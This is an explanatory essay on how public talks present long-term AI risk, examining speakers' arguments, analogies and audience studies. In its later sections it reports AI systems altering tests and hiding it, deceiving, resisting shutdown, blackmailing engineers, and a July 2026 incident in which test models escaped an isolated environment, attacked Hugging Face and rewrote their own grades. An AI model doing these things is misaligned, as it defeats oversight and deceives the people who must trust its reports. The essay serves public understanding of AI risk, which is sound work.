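# How public talks explain long-term AI risk, and how audiences respond

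## The talks, their format and the risk they describe

Long-term AI risk is the possibility that future AI systems, much more capable than present ones, will do severe and lasting damage to humanity. Since 2015, philosophers, computer scientists and writers have explained this risk to general audiences in short public talks. The best known were given at TED, a non-profit organisation that began in 1984 as a conference on technology, entertainment and design and has posted recordings of its talks online since 2006. Most speakers have argued that the danger is real and that people should act early. A few TED speakers have argued that the fear is misplaced, or that it distracts from damage AI is already doing.

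The speakers share a few terms. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count, even if everyone survived it. *Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task, so a program that only plays chess does not qualify, even if it beats every grandmaster. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems.

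The worry is that someone will build a superintelligence whose alignment turns out to be faulty, people will lose control of it, and the result will be extinction or something about as bad. A researcher whose survey answer appears in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* distinguishes two versions of this, a quick "rogue AI" event and gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they no longer have a real say. Both versions rest on the premise that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains and owe little of that dominance to their muscles or teeth. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) states this premise in *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name.

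Speakers also differ in their *frame*, the choice of what to stress: what the problem is, who causes it and what people should do about it. Two speakers can agree on nearly every fact about AI, yet one may spend the whole talk on extinction and the other on *present harms*, the damage AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation or lost jobs.

The speakers know that sceptics have called the extinction story speculative. Bostrom begins his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, by granting that some people find the subject "science fiction-y" (Amara subtitles). The complaint has substance. Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. An insurer can divide last year's house fires by the number of houses, but no comparable figures exist for a machine takeover. Researchers also disagree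 about which steps would lead from a capable system to a catastrophe and how likely each step is.

Extinction risk is easier to explain in a talk about asteroids than in one about AI. Astronomers can show craters, track orbits and calculate the energy of an impact, while speakers on AI have no comparable evidence of a past disaster to show. TEDxBend's *Speaker Guide*, a handbook from the organisers of a local TED-style event, recommends one such asteroid talk, Phil Plait's *How to defend Earth from asteroids*, as an example of the form.

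The lack of evidence doesn't show that AI will be safe, either. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky tells his audience that there is no standard scientific consensus for how things will go *well*. That is a fair reply to anyone who finds the uncertainty reassuring, though it doesn't tell listeners how worried to be. By 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *The catastrophic risks of AI*, could point to existing models that, according to TED's summary, had already "learned to deceive, cheat, self-preserve and slip out of our control". Such examples make individual steps of the story more credible, but they don't establish a frequency for the catastrophe itself.

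### The main talks

In order of date:

- The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2015), in *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, urged the TED2015 audience to work on alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence.
- The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, told TEDSummit in June 2016 that people fail to feel the alarm the subject deserves.
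- The software engineer Grady Booch (2016), in *Don't fear superintelligent AI*, told a TED@IBM audience that such fears were unwarranted.
- The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, proposed at TED2017 that engineers build machines that remain unsure what people want.
- The physicist Max Tegmark (2018), in *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, asked at TED2018 where people want the technology to take them.
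- Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *Will superintelligent AI end the world?*, gave the TED2023 audience an answer close to yes.
- The computer scientist Sasha Luccioni (2023), in *AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think*, turned a TEDWomen audience towards present harms.
- Yoshua Bengio (2025), in *Transcript of The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, warned TED2025 on 8 April 2025 about AI systems that act on their own, and offered a safer design.

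Some of these talks reached large audiences. TED's page for Harris's talk showed 6,197,515 views on 10 May 2024, and an undated copy of TED's data lists 4,632,705 for Bostrom's.

### The TED format

A TED speaker normally gets 18 minutes at most, or about 2,700 words at an ordinary speaking pace. Chris Anderson, who led TED for many years, explained that 18 minutes is "long enough to be serious and short enough to hold people's attention", according to the technology blog Techinch. In *11 ways to prepare*, the speech coach Nancy Duarte reports that he compared the limit to Twitter's, which forces people to write with discipline. Bostrom spoke for about 17 minutes, according to Class Central's *What Happens When Our Computers Get Smarter Than We Are*. Harris spoke for 14 minutes 27 seconds and Bengio for 14 minutes 52 seconds.

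The speaker is supposed to present one idea in that time. *How to Give a TED Talk* (VanderMey, 2016) lists Anderson's own tips, including to cut the topics down to a single big idea and connect every point to it. TEDxBend turns this into a procedure in which the speaker writes down all the evidence, sorts it by what a listener has to know before the next point makes sense, and then cuts everything the argument doesn't need, even things the speaker thinks are important. Citations should come after the point or in small print on a slide. The talk should not open with a string of statistics, and it should end with the audience feeling positive about the idea's chances.

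A short talk suits a single surprising finding better than it suits the argument for AI risk, which has several steps. A listener who doubts one of them has good reason to doubt the conclusion. Yudkowsky's prepared remarks took less than six minutes, about a third of the time Bostrom had for his. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says that even with 20 minutes and months of preparation he could not refute every hopeful scenario people come up with. With more time, he says, he would have tried to explain why current methods will not produce a superintelligence that is friendly or follows orders. The audience heard the conclusion and heard that reasons existed, but did not hear the reasons themselves, which a sceptic would most want to examine. This was partly Yudkowsky's choice.

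Much of the preparation goes into making the material vivid. In *AI Diagrams*, Stefanie Posavec describes designing the images for Bengio's TED talk, which had to show how agency and capability go together in humans and in AI. She began with rough wireframes to settle the order of the story, then went through many rounds of drawing with the production team. In some images she set a diagram among pages of academic papers. She writes that the papers matter, but she doubts that dense text can convey the urgency to a general audience. She may well be right, but viewers still leave without knowing what the papers say.

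Organisers also decide who gets to speak. TED publishes rules for TEDx, the programme of local events that volunteers run under its licence. Under these rules, scientific claims should rest on data that have withstood expert scrutiny, and speakers should be open about the basis for any factual claim. TED's *Select your speakers + performers* advises organisers to look up a speaker's credentials, question a professor in the field who has no connection to the speaker, or have a journalist check the work. This is a good filter for a claim about a drug trial but a weaker one for a forecast about machines that nobody has built, since two reputable professors may well give opposite answers about the forecast. The rules bind TEDx organisers and not the curators of TED's main stage, where all or nearly all of the best-known AI talks took place, but they give a fair idea of what TED wants from a talk.

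TEDx rules also forbid panels and audience questions during stage sessions. TEDxBend asks speakers to deal respectfully with counter-arguments and with reasons they might be wrong. This helps a little, but the speaker still picks the objections. TED's main stage is more flexible. A host questioned Yudkowsky for nearly half of his ten and a half minutes, and some sessions are interviews from the start and run well past the usual limit. On TED's playlist *Artificial intelligence*, as it stood on 15 June 2025, eight of the eleven recordings lasted under 18 minutes, including the warnings by Gary Marcus (14:02) and Tristan Harris (15:14). The three longer ones featured Sam Altman of OpenAI (47:29), his colleague Greg Brockman (30:09) and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (25:37). Eleven recordings are too few to establish a policy, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran an AI company himself,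 had the shortest slot. Still, a viewer working through the list would hear far more from Altman than from anyone warning about what companies like his are building.

Most people see a talk later, on video. Harris spoke in June 2016, and that October *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a post for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, described the video as recently released. Once a video is out, anyone can watch it, before or after other talks, and they may or may not see the one that contradicts it.

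### Research on TED as science communication

Researchers began measuring TED's reach before any of these AI talks took place. In *Scholars on Soap Boxes*, Sugimoto and Thelwall compared how often people watched, discussed and cited 1,202 TED videos. The average video had 517,437 views on TED's own site and another 99,184 on YouTube. The median on TED's site was lower, at 338,969, because a few very popular talks pull the average up. Together, the videos had about 620 million views on TED's site and 47 citations in the Web of Knowledge, an index of academic journals. Teachers used them more, and most of the talks appeared on at least one online course syllabus.

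The early AI talks did well by that measure. Bostrom's talk has about nine times the 2012 average number of views, and Harris's has about twelve times. The comparison somewhat overstates their success, because both talks had years to gather views on a site whose audience may have grown in the meantime. View counts also don't show whether anyone watched to the end or agreed with the talk.

*Scientists Popularizing Science*, a companion study by Sugimoto, Thelwall and colleagues (2013), identified 998 individual presenters in the same TED videos. Only 21% were academics, defined as people with a doctorate and a post at an academic institution, and 27% were women. The academics were mostly senior, and their papers drew more than three times the world average of citations. Their talks got more comments and a higher share of likes than other presenters' talks, but not significantly more views.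 The talks also did little for the academics' standing among colleagues. Citations stayed roughly flat for those who first appeared in 2008 or 2009, and citations for the 18 who appeared in 2007 were already rising beforehand.

Sugimoto and colleagues also worry about how the format affects a field, because it condenses one person's work, and often the whole discipline behind it, into 18 minutes. They call this "episodic framing", a term from research on television news for coverage that presents a single case and leaves out the wider pattern. This may do little harm to a settled science. But experts disagree sharply about AI risk, so a viewer who sees only one talk hears one position and may mistake it for the field's view.

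Some viewers do argue in the comments. In *A Community of Curious Souls*, Tsou, Thelwall and colleagues (2014) had coders sort 595 comments on science and technology talks without telling them which site each comment came from. On TED's site, 72.7% of the comments engaged with the content of the talk, compared with 56.7% on YouTube. Insults to other commenters made up 0.7% of comments on TED's site and 5.7% on YouTube. But only 7.7% of comments on one site and 8.7% on the other disagreed with a point from the talk. Comments are therefore a weak substitute for questions in the hall, and the speaker doesn't have to answer them.

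In *Science Communication through TED Talks*, Foung and Kwan repeated part of the work with 1,491 videos and found more views but fewer comments per video than a decade earlier. They used whatever videos they could get data for, so the two samples do not match, and they warn readers to look at the direction of the change, not its size. One explanation they offer is that both sites recommend videos that are already popular, which would bring the most-watched talks even more views. If so, a newer talk that responds to a popular older one starts at a disadvantage.

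The audience also differs somewhat from the general public. Sugimoto and colleagues cite web traffic data suggesting that TED's site drew a disproportionate share of visitors aged 18 to 24 and people with graduate education. The data are from 2012 and do not cover YouTube.

### Lectures outside TED

Many public talks on AI risk have no 18-minute limit. An author on a book tour often has an hour and usually takes questions at the end. The Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, give one speaker several evenings and leave time for audience questions. On a podcast, the interviewer can push back throughout. In March 2026, Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, appeared on the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Book talks are also held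 in large part to sell the book, whereas TED bars TEDx speakers from promoting their own books.

Bengio described much the same danger and remedy in two talks but opened them differently. At TED, he began by describing his son Patrick, three or four years old, playing with letter blocks and sounding out his first syllables. Two weeks later the AI safety organisation FAR.AI posted a talk in which Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, began, "I'm going to tell you about agents, a hot thing, and why it's dangerous." Agents are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions on their own. He then proposed using non-agentic systems, built to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, to monitor agentic ones.

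## Arguments and analogies that make an unseen danger believable

Bostrom, Harris, Russell and Yudkowsky all warn that people could lose control of a superintelligence, but their arguments differ. During a talk, it's hard to tell which steps the speaker argued for and which rested only on a good analogy. Writing the arguments out as premises makes this easier.

### The arguments, premise by premise

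Bostrom starts by making the present look abnormal. In Amara's transcript, he asks his audience to imagine that the Earth formed one year ago. Humans would then be ten minutes old, and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. Next he compares Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 word-like symbols, with the physicist Ed Witten. Only 250,000 generations have passed since their last common ancestor, and evolution builds complicated mechanisms slowly, so whatever makes Witten's brain different can't be very complicated. His argument then goes roughly like this:

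1. Fairly small changes in the brain made possible everything humans have achieved.
2. Another big change in what does the thinking could matter just as much. Machines could bring one, because computers face much looser physical limits than brains do.
3. A machine that reaches human level will probably soon go far beyond it.
4. A superintelligence would be extremely powerful and, at least in some scenarios, would get what it wants.
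5. High intelligence doesn't guarantee goals that humans would find worthwhile.
6. A powerful system whose goal leaves out something people care about may destroy that thing while pursuing the goal.
7. People can't count on switching such a system off or keeping it locked up.
8. So people should work out how to give it the right values before anyone builds it.

The one-year scale opens the argument but supports only part of it. It shows that the industrial era is recent and unusual, but not that another equally large change is coming. The physical limits give stronger support, since a neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second while a transistor switches billions of times.

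Bostrom uses a picture to argue that machines will soon pass humans. He says most people imagine a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein or Witten far away at the other. He redraws the line so that it starts at zero and runs through a mouse and a chimpanzee, with the idiot and Witten almost side by side near the end. On this line, AI takes many years to reach the mouse, many more to reach the chimpanzee and then the idiot, and passes Witten "a few moments later". If the redrawn line is right, the distance between the idiot and Witten is short, but how fast a machine would cross it depends on whether machines can speed up their own improvement. Bostrom calls this an intelligence explosion and barely explains it.

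Bostrom's line also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking points out that people who are good at maths also tend to have good memories and spell well, but that nothing guarantees the same pattern in a machine. So far the pattern has not held. In the slides for *AIs behaving badly*, one of his 2025 Hinton Lectures, the AI researcher Owain Evans listed maths problems that successive GPT models could solve, from two-digit multiplication in 2020 to Olympiad problems in 2025. That progress was quick, but the same slides say AI models still struggled with complex tasks that take people weeks, so such systems don't belong at any single point on the line.

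Bostrom's examples of goals taken literally are the part people tend to remember. An AI with the goal of making people smile tells jokes while it is weak. Once it is superintelligent, it takes control of the world and sticks electrodes into people's faces. Another AI, told to solve a hard mathematical problem, turns the planet into a computer. It also has a reason to act against humans, since they might stop it before it finishes. Bostrom calls these "cartoon examples" and says things probably won't go wrong in these particular ways. He doesn't explain how a program with a plan would acquire the factories, money or weapons to carry it out. He also briefly mentions decision theory and logical uncertainty as problems someone must solve.

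Harris uses fewer premises than Bostrom. He counts three of them aloud:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems.
2. People will continue to improve their intelligent machines.
3. Humans are not at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

If all three assumptions are true, people will eventually build something much more intelligent than themselves, however slowly they progress, unless something interrupts them. The argument is strong, but it supports a narrower claim than the one most viewers will take away. Davey accurately writes that the three assumptions lead to the inevitability of superintelligent AI. They don't show that it would lead to disaster, so Harris needs a further claim, that the slightest divergence between a superintelligence's goals and ours could destroy us. He supports this claim with an analogy to ants, but doesn't explain how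 the goals would come to diverge.

Harris's premise about continued progress is also weaker than he makes it sound. He asks what could stop people from improving their machines and offers nuclear war, a pandemic, an asteroid and Justin Bieber becoming president. He doesn't consider that people might decide to stop or slow down. By September 2026, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, was publicly asking the industry to slow down, as ChinaTalk's *Pacing the Frontier* discusses. That request is far from an actual slowdown, but Harris clearly should have included the possibility of a deliberate one.

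Harris then argues from speed. Electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of researchers at Stanford or MIT would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week. The multiplication is right, but a machine with fast circuits could still think slowly if each thought took a huge number of circuit operations, and a lot of research consists of waiting for experiments. His argument is stronger when he turns to the best case, in which the first superintelligence has no bad goals and works exactly as intended. Even then, its owners could become trillionaires while others starve, and rival states might go to war over a rumour that it was about to exist.

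Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, is more interested in how engineers specify goals. His argument goes:

1. Machines will eventually make better decisions than people, because they will take in more information and look further ahead.
2. Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective.
3. People are bad at stating what they really want.
4. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from interfering with it.
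5. So a very capable machine with a fixed objective is dangerous, and engineers should stop building machines that way.

King Midas illustrates the difficulty of stating what you want. He asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and died miserable and starving. To illustrate the claim about interference, Russell describes a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. The robot works out that it would fail if someone switched it off, so it disables its off switch. *Provably Beneficial AI* (Russell, 2019), the slides for a later lecture, shortens this to "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Staying on is useful for nearly any task, so the robot doesn't need a survival instinct or a fear of death to act this way.

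Russell's three principles are meant to replace the fixed objective. The machine's only purpose is to give people what they want, but it starts out unsure what that is and learns from how they behave. The Future of Life Institute describes a robot that watches someone's morning routine, discovers that coffee is important to her and starts making it without being asked. Russell says people's requests are evidence of what they want, but "it's not ground truth". Such a robot also has a reason not to disable its off switch, since a person reaching for the switch probably has information the robot lacks.

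This is an elegant answer, and of the four speakers Russell comes closest to offering a design. But the principles describe how a machine should be motivated, and engineers still need a way to train a real system to have those motivations. It's also easy to think a product meets the principles when it doesn't. One explainer, *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, says Netflix follows all three quite well. Netflix does learn from what people watch, but the company decides what the recommendations are for, and its purpose may differ from what viewers would want on reflection.

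Yudkowsky tries to make his argument depend on as few details as possible:

1. Nobody understands how modern AI systems do what they do.
2. Companies will at some point produce a system smarter than humanity.
3. Training by approval and disapproval doesn't produce a mind that still wants good things in situations unlike its training.
4. A system smart enough to be dangerous will differ from earlier ones, so methods that worked before may fail on it.
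5. People won't get a second try, because the first serious failure kills them.
6. A smarter opponent wins, even if nobody can predict how.

Yudkowsky asks listeners to accept only that things won't go well on "the first really serious, really critical try". This suits a six-minute talk because it doesn't tie him to any particular disaster. He has no time to defend his claim about training and, in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, refers the audience to a long list he has written. His prepared remarks also skip a step that Bostrom and Harris both include. He expects a "smarter and uncaring entity" to kill everyone, but doesn't explain why it would do so if it doesn't care about people.

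### Ants, Midas, chess and a smarter species

Harris supplies that missing motive with an analogy to ants. People don't hate ants, he says, and sometimes step over them on the pavement, but they destroy whole colonies to put up a building. The analogy is useful for anyone who pictures robots with a grudge, because it shows how indifference can be deadly. But listeners who accept it also accept, without hearing an argument, that the machine will be indifferent and that its projects will need the space people live in. The analogy also misrepresents the starting position, since people, unlike ants, can design, train and test the systems that might threaten them, and can object, bargain or sue, at least for now.

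The Midas story has a different problem, because AI has changed since Bostrom and Russell told it. The god granted Midas's wish literally, either because he didn't understand what Midas meant or because he didn't care. Older software does fail like this. Yascha Mounk, a political scientist who interviewed Nate Soares, describes a lecture in which teaching assistants made a peanut butter and jelly sandwich by following the students' instructions word for word, with ridiculous results. Current language models can usually identify what a user wants. In the same interview, which Persuasion also published, Soares describes users who told an AI to solve a programming problem without altering the tests that check the answer. The AI apologised for altering them, then did it again and hid what it had done. Soares concludes that it "in some sense knows what its users want" and does something else.

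A sceptic who says that a superintelligence would surely be smart enough to understand the request has found a real weakness in the Midas story, but not in the worry behind it. The story still works if the "wish" is the score a company uses in training rather than the user's instruction. If a company wants good programs but rewards passing tests, a model that learns to alter the tests gives the company what it rewarded. The myth also suggests that a wish can't be taken back, but engineers take back bad objectives all the time. The off-switch argument addresses the separate question of whether they could do so with a superintelligence.

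Yudkowsky compares humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The player can't predict Stockfish's moves without being able to play as well as it does, but can predict that it will win. This answers the common demand that anyone who warns of an AI takeover describe exactly how it would happen. The answer is fair but limited. People are confident about Stockfish because it has won a great many games, and there is no such record for a superintelligence against humanity. Chess also starts with equal forces, and only skill matters. If Stockfish started without its queen, a strong player would have a much better chance. In the real world, people start with control of the power stations, the armies and the computers the AI runs on. Chess players are also opponents by definition, so the analogy assumes conflict as well as a difference in skill.

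The comparison with a smarter species appears in more talks than any of these. Bostrom points out that a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound, yet what happens to chimpanzees depends mostly on humans. Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, included the comparison in a list of ten arguments for existential risk from AI, published in August 2024 with counterarguments to each. Grace and her co-author Nathan Young list three objections to it. Humans may dominate because they store and pass on knowledge through culture, rather than because individual humans are so clever. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't dominated them. And powerful countries have often controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent.

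The objection about culture is the most serious because it also challenges Bostrom's opening premise. If Witten's achievements owe more to libraries and universities than to his brain, a clever machine on its own might achieve less than Bostrom expects. But it wouldn't be on its own for long, because AI systems already learn from libraries and can share what they learn by copying it. The beetle objection is weaker, since elephants have little to gain from ruling beetles.

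Calling AI a species also suggests one population with shared interests that competes with ours. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who gave the 2024 lectures in Toronto, preferred "a large group of very smart people", according to Global News' *Why the ‘godfather of AI’ says Industrial Revolution-style job changes loom* (2024). He added that these "people" behave very strangely and can copy themselves onto new computers. His comparison leaves open whether they would all be on the same side. Geoffrey Hinton, who appeared with him, thinks past technologies are a poor guide, because "The internet wasn't producing beings more intelligent than us."

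### Booch's reply

According to Philosophy Talk's *Should You Fear AI?*, Grady Booch blames The Matrix, Metropolis and The Terminator for making the fear of AI worse. In Philosophy Talk's summary, he responds to these warnings by arguing that engineers are trying to build simple brains that carry out tasks, not sentient machines. If they did build something with a moral sense, he says, they would teach it their own morals. He adds that people can always unplug what they have built.

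The point about sentience fails because neither Bostrom's nor Harris's argument depends on machines being sentient. Bostrom describes intelligence as a process that steers the future towards a goal, and Harris says a machine could treat people like ants "whether they're conscious or not". The point about simple brains was more reasonable in 2016 than it is now. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have since made automating AI research a major goal, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

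Teaching is a better answer, and Bostrom largely agrees. He wants an AI that learns what people value, because writing out a list would be "a task beyond hopeless". He and Evans disagree about how hard the teaching is. Bostrom says the values have to hold in every new situation the AI might meet, including ones where nobody can easily check its behaviour. Evans has since found a reason to take that seriously. BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen* reports that after his team gave a language model some narrow extra training, it praised dictators and gave malicious advice, which he calls emergent misalignment. This doesn't show that teaching must fail, but it does show that narrow training can have large unintended effects.

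Bostrom answered Booch's argument about pulling the plug the year before Booch made it. People may depend on the system too much to switch it off, as they do with the internet, and an intelligent adversary would anticipate the attempt. Booch would need to show that neither objection applies. He is right that unplugging works on nearly every machine in use today, but it only helps if someone notices in time that it is necessary.

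Surprisingly few doubters use Booch's arguments. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted the reasons Americans gave for rejecting a 2023 statement about extinction risk. 8.8% said AI would stay under our control, and 5% said it wasn't sentient, sophisticated or autonomous enough to do harm.

### Testing the arguments on readers

If the gaps matter to audiences, some arguments should persuade them more than others. Two informal experiments have tested this, both using written arguments instead of talks.

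In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), the blogger Scott Alexander assigned about three thousand readers, by the last digit of their birth date, to read one of four essays on AI risk or an unrelated essay as a placebo. Concern rose by an average of half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The four AI risk essays did not differ significantly in their effect.

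Alexander also asked about the argument's separate steps. Readers already found it fairly likely that human-level AI would become superintelligent within 30 years, with an average of 7.3 out of 10 both before and after reading. They were much less sure that this would happen within a single year, though the average rose from 4.8 to 5.2. His readers were not typical, since about 60% knew the debate at least pretty well. One commenter also suspected that some of them were being polite to a writer they liked.

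Grace and Young polled a broader audience, about 570 members of the American public, over four rounds, with 500 people in the main one. They published the results in September 2024 in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the likelihood again. Ten of the arguments came from the AI Impacts list. The eleventh, a control, was presented as an argument about a threat to humanity but argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

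In the main round, 65% of people gave the same estimate twice, 20% raised theirs and 15% lowered it. Leaving out the control, the average estimate rose by about 1.3%. The first estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so they had plenty of room to rise or fall.

The control ranked third best for compellingness but third worst at raising estimates, which suggests that the ratings measured something other than the quality of the argument. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to zero.

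The arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of hand:

- People with much more power might choose futures that others would find catastrophic.
- AI might help people develop other dangerous technologies.
- Events might move too fast for people to control.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky mostly rely on the second-species argument and the one about competent agents with the wrong goals, and both ranked below these. The ranking is not very reliable, though, because only about 45 of the 500 people saw each of the eleven arguments. Grace also calls the poll "small and scrappy" and says it had no careful error checking.

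The argument from expert opinion did worst. People read that typical experts often put the chance of disaster at figures like 0.4% to 5%. One reader of the post suggested that people moved towards these figures, which were well below their starting average of 24%. This seems the most likely explanation, and it would mean the argument failed because the figures were reassuring.

Adding counterarguments had a larger effect than any of this. In the first round, each argument was printed with objections below it, and 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. When Grace and Young removed the objections, estimates rose overall. Forty people is a tiny sample, but the result should worry anyone who relies on a one-sided talk, since viewers will eventually hear the objections.

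### From thought experiments to incidents

Speakers have recently had more actual events to point to. In February 2023, the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned a workshop audience that his talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), would be "a little bit on the crazier end". In November 2026, he gave three public Hinton Lectures on the same subject, starting from things that had already happened.

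In his 2025 talks, Bengio cited laboratory examples of deception and self-preservation, and worried that more capable agents could do the same things with much worse results. On a World Economic Forum podcast, he described systems that might hack other computers to copy themselves, or even blackmail the engineer in charge of replacing them. Like Bostrom, he admitted that much of this feels like science fiction. Laboratory findings of this kind support Russell's coffee argument quite directly, because they show that a system can resist interference without anyone having asked it to. But researchers usually set up the situation themselves, so the findings are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

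Christiano's argument starts from how companies train AI systems. From the lectures and the reports on them, it goes like this:

1. Training rewards high scores, and the resulting models pursue high scores, sometimes by cheating.
2. When trainers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.
3. AI systems will soon be far more capable, especially if they take over AI research.
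4. The same kind of failure in a far more capable system could include attempts to remove people's control.
5. Nobody has yet shown that the available fixes work well enough.
6. So there is a high risk that AI systems take control within a few years.

Christiano's main evidence for the first two premises is an incident in July 2026. In his account, reported in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), OpenAI was testing new models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and the models found that cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks. Before OpenAI noticed, they had got onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, to learn more about how OpenAI was grading them. In less than a week they had taken over parts of OpenAI's internal system and were giving themselves high marks.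 Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that Christiano also cited a British government test in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude tried to slip malicious code into a public software package.

The July incident is strong evidence for some of the old premises. In 2015 Bostrom asked how confident anyone could be that an AI in a secure software environment wouldn't find a bug, and answered "probably not very confident". The incident proved him right, even though the systems involved were well short of superintelligence. It also supports the claims that training can produce behaviour the developers never wanted and that an AI system can do harm without malice. Booch's argument that people could unplug a dangerous AI also looks less reassuring, since the people who could have done so didn't know they needed to.

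Such accounts still need careful wording. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* complains that even leading researchers describe AI agents in very human terms. The writer tries to look only at what the programs did, not at what they supposedly wanted. He compares the problem to drafting a contract, where the other side can follow the wording and still defeat the purpose. His approach is useful because saying "the models wanted high scores" assumes that they have goals, while saying "the models broke into the system that graded them" only describes what they did. The plainer description is still alarming, because an attack does the same damage whether or not the models wanted anything.

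According to the published summary of Christiano's lectures, the July incident followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt but lacked two important escalations: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. The extinction argument depends most on those two things. Before the lectures, Christiano said in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”* that this and similar events had caused "very small-scale harms", and that scaling them up to very powerful systems "might" make the harms irreversible. In Toronto he asked what would happen if the same kind of failure occurred with the AI systems of 2028, a good question that the July incident doesn't answer.

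Christiano tries to fill in the middle of the story that Bostrom left out. With three evenings, he has room to describe how an AI might take over one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies until it was too strong to stop. Listeners can at least argue with this scenario, which they can't do with an unspecified winning move by Stockfish. But it is still hypothetical, and Christiano also falls back on the old analogy when he calls AI a second species, more numerous and more intelligent than humans.

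The evidence on capability is better, though it also ends in extrapolation. Christiano cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that AI systems completed under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and around 40% now. He also said that AI had advanced mathematics more during October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way. BetaKit notes his caveat that machine learning is messier and short of computing power. He argues that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. He is right that progress has been fast, but his forecast depends heavily on that pace continuing.

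Audiences also have to take some of this on trust. Christiano complained that companies hold the key information. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent weeks at Anthropic looking at private data and reached a conclusion similar to his about the pace of AI research, but they couldn't publish the results. A listener in 2015 could check Bostrom's reasoning just by thinking it through, whereas in 2026 there is much more evidence, but outsiders can't see some of the most important parts.

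Some people had expected real incidents to persuade the public where arguments hadn't. An earlier post, *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, predicted more frightening behaviour from AI systems and urged safety advocates to be ready to use the opportunity wisely. The writer Jasmine Sun told ChinaTalk that by mid-August 2026 people had noticed the Hugging Face attack, but it wasn't yet a huge story. She thinks it grew when it ran into existing anger about data centres and AI companies. If she's right, the incident persuaded people partly because they were ready to think badly of the industry.

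Some people accept the incidents but not the conclusion drawn from them. Antena 3 also reports that the AI researcher Gary Marcus had earlier said AI could worsen serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, but that he saw no credible near-term scenario in which humanity dies out. An attack like the one in July is about as consistent with his view as with Christiano's.

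## Saying how likely, how soon and how large

In October 2026, Alex Turner told the NDTV World Summit in India that he saw about one chance in three of advanced AI wiping out humanity or throwing civilisation disastrously off course. Turner is an AI safety researcher who used to work at Google DeepMind. According to NDTV Profit, he said the figure was an intuition based on his experience in the field rather than on a formal model.

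Turner's figure can only describe how confident he is, because there are no past cases to count, and another researcher with the same evidence could honestly say 2%. Listeners can still learn from it that he thinks disaster is less likely than not but far more likely than the risks they normally accept, which they couldn't learn from "I'm worried." Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 30% forecasts by seeing whether it rains on about 30% of those days, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction this way.

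### Outcome, period and condition

A probability of catastrophe means little unless the speaker says what would happen, by when, and what people are assumed to do in the meantime. Christiano is more careful about this than most speakers. In the first of his Hinton Lectures, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, but told his audience that no quantitative model or set of similar past cases could supply a number. He still estimated the chance at roughly 50% if the world builds AI as quickly and easily as it can. He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he doesn't expect people to take the very fastest route. For realistic policies, he gave no figure and said only that the risk remains exceptionally high. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems are in control and nobody can stop them. He thinks many people might well die in a takeover, but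 his 50% estimate is not the chance that everyone does.

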